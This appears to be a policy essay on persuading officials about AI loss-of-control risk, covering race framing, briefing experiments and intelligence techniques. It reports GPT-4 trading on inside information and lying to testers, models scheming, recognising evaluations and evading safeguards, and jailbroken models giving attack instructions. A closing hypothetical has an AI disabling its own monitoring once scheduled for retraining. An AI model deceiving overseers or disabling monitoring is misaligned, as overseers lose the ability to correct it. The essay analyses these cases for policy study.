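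Beall's division of the race in two lets politicians keep their rivalry with China and still worry about loss of control. But the two races overlap, since the same companies, chips and researchers can serve both, so a Congress that followed his advice on the first race could unintentionally speed up the second. Politicians can also follow only the half of his advice they like. They can cut regulation without China's agreement, while a treaty needs verification that he only hoped would be possible.

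In September 2026 Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the same committee, wrote to the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI that "neither the US nor China wins" if humans lose control of AI. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), he asked whether they planned to build AI that improves itself, whether they could switch off a system that escaped control, and whether they would allow independent inspections. They had not answered his earlier request to join American laboratories in slowing down. His letters show that the argument has reached Congress, but he already favoured a slowdown, so they are not evidence that it changes minds.

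It is less clear how far the argument has reached the Chinese leadership. Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined Tegmark at a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, where speakers stressed that no country can manage the risks of advanced AI alone (Pekingnology). However, the scholars do not speak for the Chinese government. Khanna evidently considered the question open, since he asked the American intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi Jinping and the Communist Party understand the danger of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

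Other members of Congress still describe the race as a contest that one side wins. In June 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported warnings from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks that China was eroding America's lead, under the headline *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin (2026)). An official who hears Khanna's message will probably hear this one too.

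### A worked example

The discount *d*, introduced earlier, is the weight a leader gives to losses from the home program when equal losses from a rival count as 1. If the argument works as intended, it moves *d* toward 1. Whether this changes the leader's choice depends on the probabilities. The table shows three cases with invented figures, assuming that a catastrophe and a rival's win would do equal harm. Each score is an expected loss, and the leader picks the option with the lower score.

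| Case | Option | Own AI causes catastrophe | Rival's AI causes catastrophe | Rival wins | Score at *d* = 0.5 | Score at *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High own-program risk | Race | 30% | – | 10% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | Slow down | 10% | – | 25% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Low own-program risk | Race | 5% | – | 10% | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| | Slow down | 2% | – | 25% | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Rival keeps racing | Race | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
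| | Slow down | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When own-program risk is high, the argument can change the decision. A leader who gives losses from their own program half weight (*d* = 0.5) prefers racing, which scores 0.25 against 0.30 for slowing down (lower is better). At full weight (*d* = 1), the same leader prefers slowing down, which scores 0.35 against 0.40 for racing. The two scores are equal when 0.3*d* + 0.10 = 0.1*d* + 0.25, which gives *d* = 0.75, so an argument that raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.7 corrects part of the error without changing the choice.

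Some leaders may assume that whoever builds superintelligence first has won, which gives them a *d* of 0. In the first row of the table, they see only a 10% chance of losing because they count the 30% chance of catastrophe as winning. The argument is most useful for these leaders because it points out a counting mistake that they can check without new evidence about AI.

When own-program risk is low, the argument does not change which choice is better. Racing adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and lowers the rival's chance of winning by 15. Racing scores better at both values of *d*, and slowing down would be better only if *d* were above 5. A leader who believes these figures and races has not made an error that reframing could correct. To change this leader's mind, an adviser would need evidence that a catastrophe is more likely than the leader thinks.

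Someone who agreed with Compton could also dispute the assumption that the two harms are equal. If a catastrophe were twice as bad as a rival's win, the switch in the first case would come at *d* = 0.375, so a leader with a *d* of 0.5 would slow down despite the discount. Persuading a leader that extinction is worse than subjection may therefore have more effect than persuading them to treat the two equally. But it changes the leader's values, and no evidence about AI can show that the old values were mistaken.

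### When the rival keeps racing

In the third case in the table, the rival races whatever the leader does, and a catastrophe caused by its AI would hurt both countries. If the leader slows down, the rival is more likely to finish first, and therefore more likely both to win and to lose control of its AI. Racing now has the better score even at *d* = 1, by 0.45 to 0.55. It still raises the risk of a catastrophe from the home program by 20 points, but it lowers the risk of one from the rival's program by 15 points, so the total risk rises by only 5 points.

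The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes this reasoning further, arguing that if all countries share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, states will treat the risk as a "cost of doing business" and race anyway. This is a plausible forecast of how governments might behave, but it would be poor advice in most cases, since a danger does not become smaller for one country because others face it too. A leader can reasonably ignore the shared risk only when slowing down would hardly reduce it, as in the third case.

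Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. Suppose the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will develop it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its survival will go ahead, and in the formula it would do so at any *d* below 2. So accepting that loss of control is as bad as defeat does not by itself make a state slow down.

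For that reason they turn to cooperation. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10*q* points from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9.

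One in nine is a low threshold, but it depends on the assumption that racing alone brings only 2 points. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to think it at least as likely as not that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. The argument that an uncontrolled AI is a defeat gives states a reason to expect less from racing alone, provided they also think loss of control is fairly likely.

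An agreement can help more than correcting the discount. Suppose that in the third case a treaty led both countries to slow down, leaving a 10% chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own program, a 5% chance of one from the rival's, and a 10% chance that the rival wins. The scores would be 0.20 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.25 at *d* = 1, both better than racing, so even a leader who applies the discount would sign. These figures depend on the rival keeping the treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without verification and the threat of force.

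Roussel and colleagues also describe an outcome they call Subversion, in which a state that is well ahead pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A message that persuades Washington might therefore fail in Beijing, or the other way round, even if both governments find the reasoning equally clear.

### What framing experiments show

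Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran the largest relevant experiment on people in office. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (Schiff and Schiff). They randomly assigned six versions of the email, each pairing a story, expert information or background about the think tank with a theme of either economic and international competition or social and ethical questions. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Each email invited the legislator to a webinar, and the researchers recorded who clicked the links, registered and attended.

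*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the background email, and expert information raised it by 28%. These gains are relative, so if 100 out of 1,000 offices responded to the background email, about 134 would respond to a story. In both parties, the ethical theme attracted as much engagement as the competitive one. This is evidence against the assumption that politicians will attend to AI risk only if someone describes it as a contest with China.

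The experiment measured attention, not what the legislators believed afterwards or how they voted. Staff may have clicked some of the links. State legislators do not run AI programs or deal with Beijing, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared. No version of the email presented a failure of America's own AI as a way of losing to China.

Economic arguments did better in a later study of Congress. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI, members later did too, but only when the public discussed the economic side of AI, not ethics or geopolitics. If anything, this suggests that advocates should describe loss of control as an economic disaster. The result rests on the timing of messages, though, so some outside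 event could have prompted both groups to speak.

Experience in office does not seem to make politicians less sensitive to wording. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel choice problems from psychology experiments. The wording of a problem strongly affected which risks the politicians would take, and overall they were at least as prone to common errors of choice as other citizens. An advocate could therefore use wording to make a politician more cautious, but someone else could reverse the change in the same way, which makes reframing an unreliable way to correct a judgment.

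In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman found that framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people also met the opposite description or talked with others who had. People often hear both descriptions, as officials in Washington do when one colleague speaks of a supervillain and another says that nobody wins. If reframing changes their judgment only until they hear the other description, it has not corrected much. But people who have understood that finishing first can still mean losing may continue to believe it when someone reminds them about China.

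### The objection that race language strengthens the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it can encourage the parties to cut corners on safety and can make cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later chapter, which Rendall and colleagues cite, is titled *The most dangerous fiction*. If he and Cave are right, an adviser who says "losing control means losing the race" reinforces the idea that there is a race, even if the aim is to make it safer.

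This could backfire in the model. Take the first case in the table, in which a leader with a *d* of 0.5 prefers to race. An adviser's briefing raises *d* to 1, but its talk of a contest also raises the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival wins if America slows down, from 25% to 35%. The score for slowing down becomes 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45, against 0.40 for racing, so the leader still races even though the discount is completely gone. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the higher estimate would also be a new error.

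Race language may also influence which officials handle the problem. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that the definition of a policy problem helps determine who has a say in it and which solutions look suitable. They studied state AI laws through case studies and a survey of 129 legislative offices, and found that people who wanted a law could place AI in whichever policy area was politically easiest. A similar choice exists at the national level, where presenting loss of control as a kind of defeat by an enemy gives the problem to officials whose usual tools are secrecy, export controls and force.

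Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once a government regards a rival's loss of control as a threat to its own survival, it has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres. They think this would promote stability, since no state would bid for dominance if it expected an attack. But sabotage could also start a war, and leaders might choose it without looking harder at their own country's AI program. Evaluators who count only support for "action on loss of control" would record support for sabotage as a success.

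Talk of losing can itself affect a leader's choice because, as the earlier example of the $900 loss suggested, people who see only losses ahead tend to gamble. A leader who hears that both racing and caution could end in defeat may choose whichever option offers some chance of avoiding it. Depending on the leader, that could be a treaty or a desperate attempt to win the race.

Describing the machines as winners can also mislead, because it suggests an opponent that wants to beat humanity. Officials might look for signs of hostility and relax when they find none. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence could do great harm without ill will, for instance by using resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

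The usual defense of this framing is that officials already talk of a race. Beall told the committee he was grateful for headlines about an AI race because they showed that Americans had at least partly woken up to the challenge, and then he tried to redefine the word. An adviser who refuses to discuss the rival may not get a second meeting. In RAND's Two Moonshots game, the players most concerned about falling behind China recommended accelerating AI development or countering China's progress, and a briefing that ignored China would have had little to offer them.

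The reply is reasonable for leaders who already think in terms of a race, since race language adds nothing to what they believe, but it is weaker for everyone else. The legislators the Schiffs studied engaged with ethical questions as readily as with competition, so an adviser who uses race language with an undecided audience may give up neutrality without gaining anything. The safest wording for such an audience would name the danger to the country without naming an opponent.

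A survey experiment could separate the useful part of the message from the harmful part. Researchers would give each official one of four short briefings containing the same facts about AI. The first would describe loss of control without mentioning a rival. The second would say that the country must stay ahead of China, and the third would repeat this and add that an AI nobody controls defeats both sides. The fourth would list only the facts. The officials would then estimate the chance of a Chinese win, state how much they would pay to remove equal dangers from home and abroad, and choose among a slowdown, a treaty, faster development and sabotage.

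Presenting loss of control as defeat would be worthwhile if the third group treated the two dangers more equally than the first and fourth groups did, without raising its estimate of a Chinese win. A week later, half of each group should read a speech about the Chinese "supervillain" and answer the same questions again.

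## Briefing officials on red-team findings and AI risk

Unlike reframing, a red-team briefing gives officials new evidence by showing what an AI system did when testers tried to make it fail. A complete briefing describes the test, reports how the model behaved, and gives a conclusion about whether and on what terms the system should be released.

Government leaders saw a red-team demonstration at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. Members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce gave it, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the test, which put OpenAI's GPT-4 under varying degrees of pressure in a simulated setting to see whether it would trade shares on inside information. GPT-4 did so consistently, and it lied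 when the testers asked about the trade. Apollo concluded that developers need tests that reveal when a model can deceive its overseers, so that nobody builds or releases a model that might cheat on its safety tests.

An official who hears that experts put the chance of losing control of AI at 5% can't check the figure, but a demonstration can disprove something the official already believes. García Martínez leads the British briefings of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown. Someone who thinks software does only what its programmers wrote will put the chance of loss of control near zero, and a single lie from GPT-4 is enough to disprove that assumption.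 The lie is much less useful to an official who already accepts that AI can misbehave and wants to know how often it does.

A demonstration can also make up for a lack of experience. In the earlier *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls a staffer who said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She often jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better feel for the coming changes than any polished pitch. She is probably right, but this is a little worrying because a backflip isn't evidence about loss of control.

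### What officials have seen

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a well-known demonstration in which Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a small box into a White House briefing. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab website dates the demonstration to 2023 and adds that the biologist Kevin Esvelt had asked ChatGPT for instructions and received accurate ones, along with a list of raw materials to buy.

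In October of that year President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took the biological provisions as a sign that the White House considered this a major concern. The test tubes may have contributed, but the timing alone is not enough to show it. President Trump revoked the order, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at times since his return nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity. The effect of a briefing can be lost when a new administration replaces the officials who heard it.

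Advocacy groups have since taken demonstrations to Congress. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* announced live displays by research teams in a House office building. Westover and Blair's display, described in *AI Strategic Deception*, showed an AI deceiving people. Their written account opens with a warning about extinction and a poll in which 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI. Readers therefore see the policy before the finding, which is an odd order if the aim is to have the finding judged on its merits.

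In late 2025 the nonprofit CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The demonstration corrected a specific false belief at one congressional office where, according to CivAI, senior staff were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented such output.

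The Department of Homeland Security ran a similar session for House members in April 2026. Its researchers asked an ordinary model and an "abliterated" one, whose mechanism for refusing dangerous requests had been removed, to plan an attack on celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. Members could also try altered models themselves. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). Members said afterwards that the session had made regulating AI feel more urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

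Most of these demonstrations showed a person misusing AI. Only the two on deception showed a model acting against its operators. An official could therefore leave the April session much more worried about terrorists but no more worried about loss of control. Representative Andy Ogles concluded that the wrong person was now more likely to get hold of these tools. That was sensible given what he saw, but he was treating AI as a weapon to keep from enemies.

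### A demonstration that argued for speed

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The next month its executives demonstrated Mythos to Garbarino's committee. An aide who attended told Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) that the session showed how urgent it was to give federal agencies access to the most advanced American models. The aide also wanted America's lead over China to last. Members discussed safeguards and how to keep advanced chips from China.

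The demonstration informed the committee, but it was relevant to both losses that officials weigh when deciding whether to race. A model that can break into critical systems makes both an accident at home and a rival with the same model look more dangerous. If an official's estimates of the two losses rise by the same proportion, the choice stays the same. An official who hears mostly about China during the session may come out more willing to race.

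In a similar episode, the White House considered giving the government a formal role in vetting new models, a change that Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) linked to Mythos. The resulting order would have let companies volunteer their models for review before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had phoned him that morning to pass on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down.

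Twelve days later Trump signed a version of the order after all, but it kept review voluntary. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's new caution to Mythos, to evidence of models evading their safeguards, and to a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its AI. A demonstration may therefore have been one of several causes. Later that month the government went further, and a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Representative Ted Lieu explains that officials had judged the models' safeguards too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. The government will evidently restrain an American company over a specific, testable weakness, at least when the danger is hacking.

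### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI's campaign in Britain has produced the most detailed figures on briefing lawmakers about loss of control. Its staff offer parliamentarians a 45-minute meeting, then ask them to sign a statement. They begin the meeting with a list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, because García Martínez found that her word alone carried little weight. She then explains how developers train AI systems, and illustrates loss of control with Apollo's later experiments on models that scheme against their instructions.

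The statement is more modest than the briefing might suggest. It mentions extinction only to note that others have called it a priority. Signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they urge the UK to deliver on its existing promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Signing doesn't commit a politician to a vote, a budget or a pause, but it does put their name beside the word "extinction", which staffers had warned García Martínez nobody would accept.

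By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed the statement. By February 2026 she had held 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. ControlAI's founder, Andrea (2026), said that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs sign.

Two members of a group that works with ControlAI compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. One of them, who writes as lgonza, and a co-author counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed. That rate would yield about 78 signatures from 160 meetings, so perhaps a third of the signatories joined in some other way, such as by email. García Martínez says that growth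 sped up after 40 or 50 had signed, because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs found it easier to follow people they trusted. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence that the briefing itself persuades politicians.

Andrea says ControlAI began by contacting all lawmakers. About 46 of the 650 MPs in the Commons had signed by May 2026, so the share among everyone it approached was about 7%. Those who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails, although García Martínez also won over some by writing repeatedly.

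The table shows some of the campaigns in the comparison. The yearly rates follow from lgonza's totals.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
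| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |

The comparison places ControlAI at or near the top for speed. ControlAI did recruit quickly, but two campaigns recruited faster at Westminster. The comparison also counts its 16 months from December 2024, whereas García Martínez says the briefings and requests for signatures began in September 2024. Over 20 months, ControlAI's total comes to 75 a year. In ControlAI's favour, 61% of the public already supported the People's Pledge when it began, and the Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which was easy for an MP to sign. When ControlAI started, only one serving legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

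Everyone who has published these figures has a stake in them. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the group to which lgonza and the co-author belong, and ControlAI supplied data and commented on their draft. lgonza and the co-author disclose these ties and invite criticism, but they also recommend giving ControlAI more money. Andrea's report ends with an appeal to donors. Readers can check the published names of supporters but not the number of meetings that ended without a signature, which only ControlAI knows.

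In Canada the request is bolder. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that by November 2026 ControlAI's representative in Canada had briefed more than 135 lawmakers, and over 40 had publicly supported the statement. One supporter signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs, so a signature does not necessarily mean that one person heard a briefing and changed their mind.

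In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask him to back a bill banning superintelligence. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month a minister restated the existing policy, under which current regulators deal with most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The campaign had mostly reached people who do not run departments. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

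Politicians can easily worry about superintelligence and also want their country to compete in AI. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the parliamentary campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean guardrails and also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She may be right to want both, but we can't tell from her signature how she would weigh the danger from a British program against the danger of falling behind.

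ControlAI's briefing is persuasion by the standard in the first section because it aims at a fixed conclusion. García Martínez can fairly reply that MPs constantly hear about AI's benefits from technology companies, so a one-sided briefing may give them a more balanced view. Rough (2026) also offers MPs a neutral introduction to the subject in *AI safety*, written for the House of Commons Library, and notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are.

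### An evening at Harvard

A survey at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026 measured how much the event changed attendees' estimates of the danger, which signatures do not show. The attendees were members of the public, not officials. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across anonymous surveys taken before and after the event.

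The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer was already in the 40% to 60% range before the event, and it rose to the 60% to 80% range afterwards. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the changes down by how much people said they had known about the subject. One person had known nothing about it.

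| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers raised their estimates, while self-described experts did not. Only two experts changed their answers, so their average is nearly meaningless, but among the other groups, those with less expertise clearly raised their estimates more. The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers ended with higher ones than experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. If so, newcomers may have raised their estimates too much. Or the experts may already have known the arguments and had no reason to update. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, after about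 an hour.

No comparison group heard a different talk, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Soares co-wrote both the paper and the book he was promoting. The audience had chosen to come, and its starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which didn't include the words about unimpeded companies. Researchers' views may have shifted since then. Nobody can say whether the move from 50% to 70% brought this audience closer to the truth.

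### Field experiments on officials

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran a much better test of how briefings affect politicians. He worked with a staff member of the veterans' caucus in an American state legislature, who briefed legislators one at a time on bills concerning veterans. Zelizer picked the bills for briefing at random, so he could compare support for them with support for the rest. He measured what legislators did in office, whereas the Schiffs measured clicks on emails about AI.

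The briefings raised cosponsorship by 60% over its usual rate. The staff member criticised one bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. An honest briefer who can raise or lower support comes close to the first section's idea of debiasing. The effect was largest when the briefer and the legislator were alike. The briefings convinced legislators who already leaned towards a bill but not those who leaned against it, so the two sides moved further apart. A briefing on AI might likewise persuade mainly officials who already worry about it.

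*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to see research results, and they revised their beliefs after reading them. In the other, some mayors learned of evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

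The decision was easy, however. A mayor who expects a $1 letter to bring in $0.90 will send it once a study raises that estimate to $1.20. The letter costs little, hardly anybody campaigns against it, and no other town gains if it fails. A leader who slows an AI program gives up a lot, angers powerful companies, and may hand a rival the lead. Veterans' bills are more like the letters than like a pause. In the low-risk case from the last section, a briefing would have to raise the estimated extra risk of racing from 3 points to over 15 before even a leader with no discount should slow down.

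In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville found that officials who saw evaluations of development programs responded more to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. The officials also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If leaders treat AI in the same way, they will respond more to news that a safeguard works than to news that it fails, and they may give one striking test as much weight as a large set of tests.

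### Does a staged test exaggerate the danger?

Testers choose the situation, apply the pressure, and decide which results to show. An official may fairly ask whether a model that lies in their invented trading firm would lie in a real one. Apollo says that its test was a simulation and that the model executed no real trades, but points out that nobody told GPT-4 to deceive anyone. The test therefore showed more than obedience, because the model lied while trying to be helpful. A test on a live market would have meant real insider trading, so Apollo had little choice about the setting.

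That answers the charge of trickery, but testers can still mislead officials by choosing which results to show. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail any one test half the time, and a safe model would fail 10% of the time. If the testers choose a single test in advance and the model fails it, the official should raise the estimate to about 36%. If they run 20 independent tests and show only a failure, the estimate should rise to only about 11%, because a safe model has an 88% chance of failing at least one of the 20. If they report that the model failed two of the 20, the official should become much less worried than before, since a dangerous model would almost never fail so few. Apollo reported that the model it tested deceived consistently and under varying pressure, which is more informative than a single run, but Apollo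 still chose the trading scenario.

Tests can also understate risk, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In March 2025 Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified when it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. An official who dismisses every bad result as staged should therefore distrust good results too.

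Demonstrations of misuse raise a different doubt, about whether the instructions would work. TIME's reporter could not tell whether CivAI's recipes would produce a virus. Anthropic had earlier tested how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped novices and judged it below the threshold for danger, and Google said it could not verify the results without seeing the research. CivAI answered that independent biologists had found the steps "by and large correct". The same doubt applies to the congressman's statement that altered models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, because the answer may not have been a working design. CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible" because people can use the demonstrations themselves. Using one proves that the model gives the answer, but an official with no training in biology cannot tell whether the answer is right.

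Officials also suspect the motives of the people warning them. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that company heads exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. She replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. The suspicion is more plausible when a company demonstrates its own product, as Anthropic did with Mythos while federal agencies were deciding whether to buy from it.

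Garbarino avoided part of the problem by typing his own question, so his result did not depend on what the researchers had picked. A government testing institute could address it more fully by publishing its list of tests before it sees a model and then reporting every result. Ministers would then learn, from people with nothing to sell them, how many times the model failed and out of how many attempts.

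## Structured analytic techniques from intelligence work

A minister who learns how often an AI model failed its tests still has to judge what the failures mean. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem with incomplete evidence about foreign governments, and they use structured analytic techniques to avoid accepting a favourite explanation too easily. Richards Heuer and Jack Davis of the CIA developed some of the best-known techniques as optional aids. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, Congress required American agencies to use such methods, and they became a standard part of analysts' training.

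Structured analytic techniques were designed mostly for analyzing other countries. The introduction to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents the analyst's task as understanding adversaries and other foreign actors. To examine the risks of their own side's AI program, analysts would have to apply the same procedures to their own side.

### Five ways to question a plan

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army manual, gives steps for most of the common techniques. In a key assumptions check, which takes an hour or two, analysts write down their current judgment and list every premise it depends on, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true, keep only the essential ones, and note what would undermine them.

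A leader might judge that the country should race because China is close behind. That judgment might rest on the premises that staff would notice if their AI deceived them, that they could switch it off, that China is as close as reports suggest, and that whoever finishes first has won. The last premise is the counting mistake that gives a leader a *d* of 0, so this check can expose an extreme discount directly. Checking the premise about China can also reduce the perceived threat from China.

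Devil's advocacy gives someone the job of building the best case against the prevailing view, first from evidence the group has ignored and then from new evidence. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each develop the strongest argument for a competing view and present it to a jury of colleagues. The handbook suggests assigning analysts to the side they normally oppose.

High-impact/low-probability analysis starts from an event that most people consider unlikely. Analysts define the event precisely, work out plausible routes to it, and list the early signs of each route. In a related technique, "What if?" analysis, they assume that the event has happened and reason backwards. RAND's players did much the same in 2025 when they traced the robot attacks back to what could have prevented them. As with wargames, people who use either technique to consider several routes to a disaster tend to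 overestimate its total probability.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which takes no more than half an hour. Team members imagine that their plan has failed embarrassingly. Each spends several minutes alone writing down possible reasons, and then they read them out in turn, combine the lists and revise the plan. Writing alone matters because a group may otherwise overlook good ideas, and a junior engineer may not volunteer a worry after the director has spoken.

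### A matrix for a strange training run

Heuer explains his own technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in a chapter of that name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts first list every reasonable explanation, then the evidence, including things they would expect to see but don't. They put the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. They check along each row how well one item fits every explanation, and drop items that fit all of them equally. Then they read down the columns, trying to reject explanations. Finally, they check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, report on all the explanations, and name future events that would change their minds.

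Suppose a laboratory finds that two hours of monitoring logs from a training run are missing. An engineer may have made a mistake, a rival may have sabotaged the system, or the AI may have disabled its own monitoring. In the table, which uses invented evidence, a plus means that an item fits the explanation, a minus means that it counts against the explanation, and a zero means that it is irrelevant. The percentages show how likely we would be to see each item if the explanation were true, which Heuer suggests estimating for a more exact version.

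| Evidence | Engineering error | Sabotage by a rival | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours of logs are missing | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
| An engineer changed the logging software that afternoon | + (30%) | 0 (10%) | 0 (10%) |
| The records show no outside login | + (90%) | − (30%) | + (90%) |
| The gap began minutes after staff scheduled the AI for retraining | − (5%) | − (5%) | + (50%) |
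| Number of minuses | 1 | 2 | 0 |

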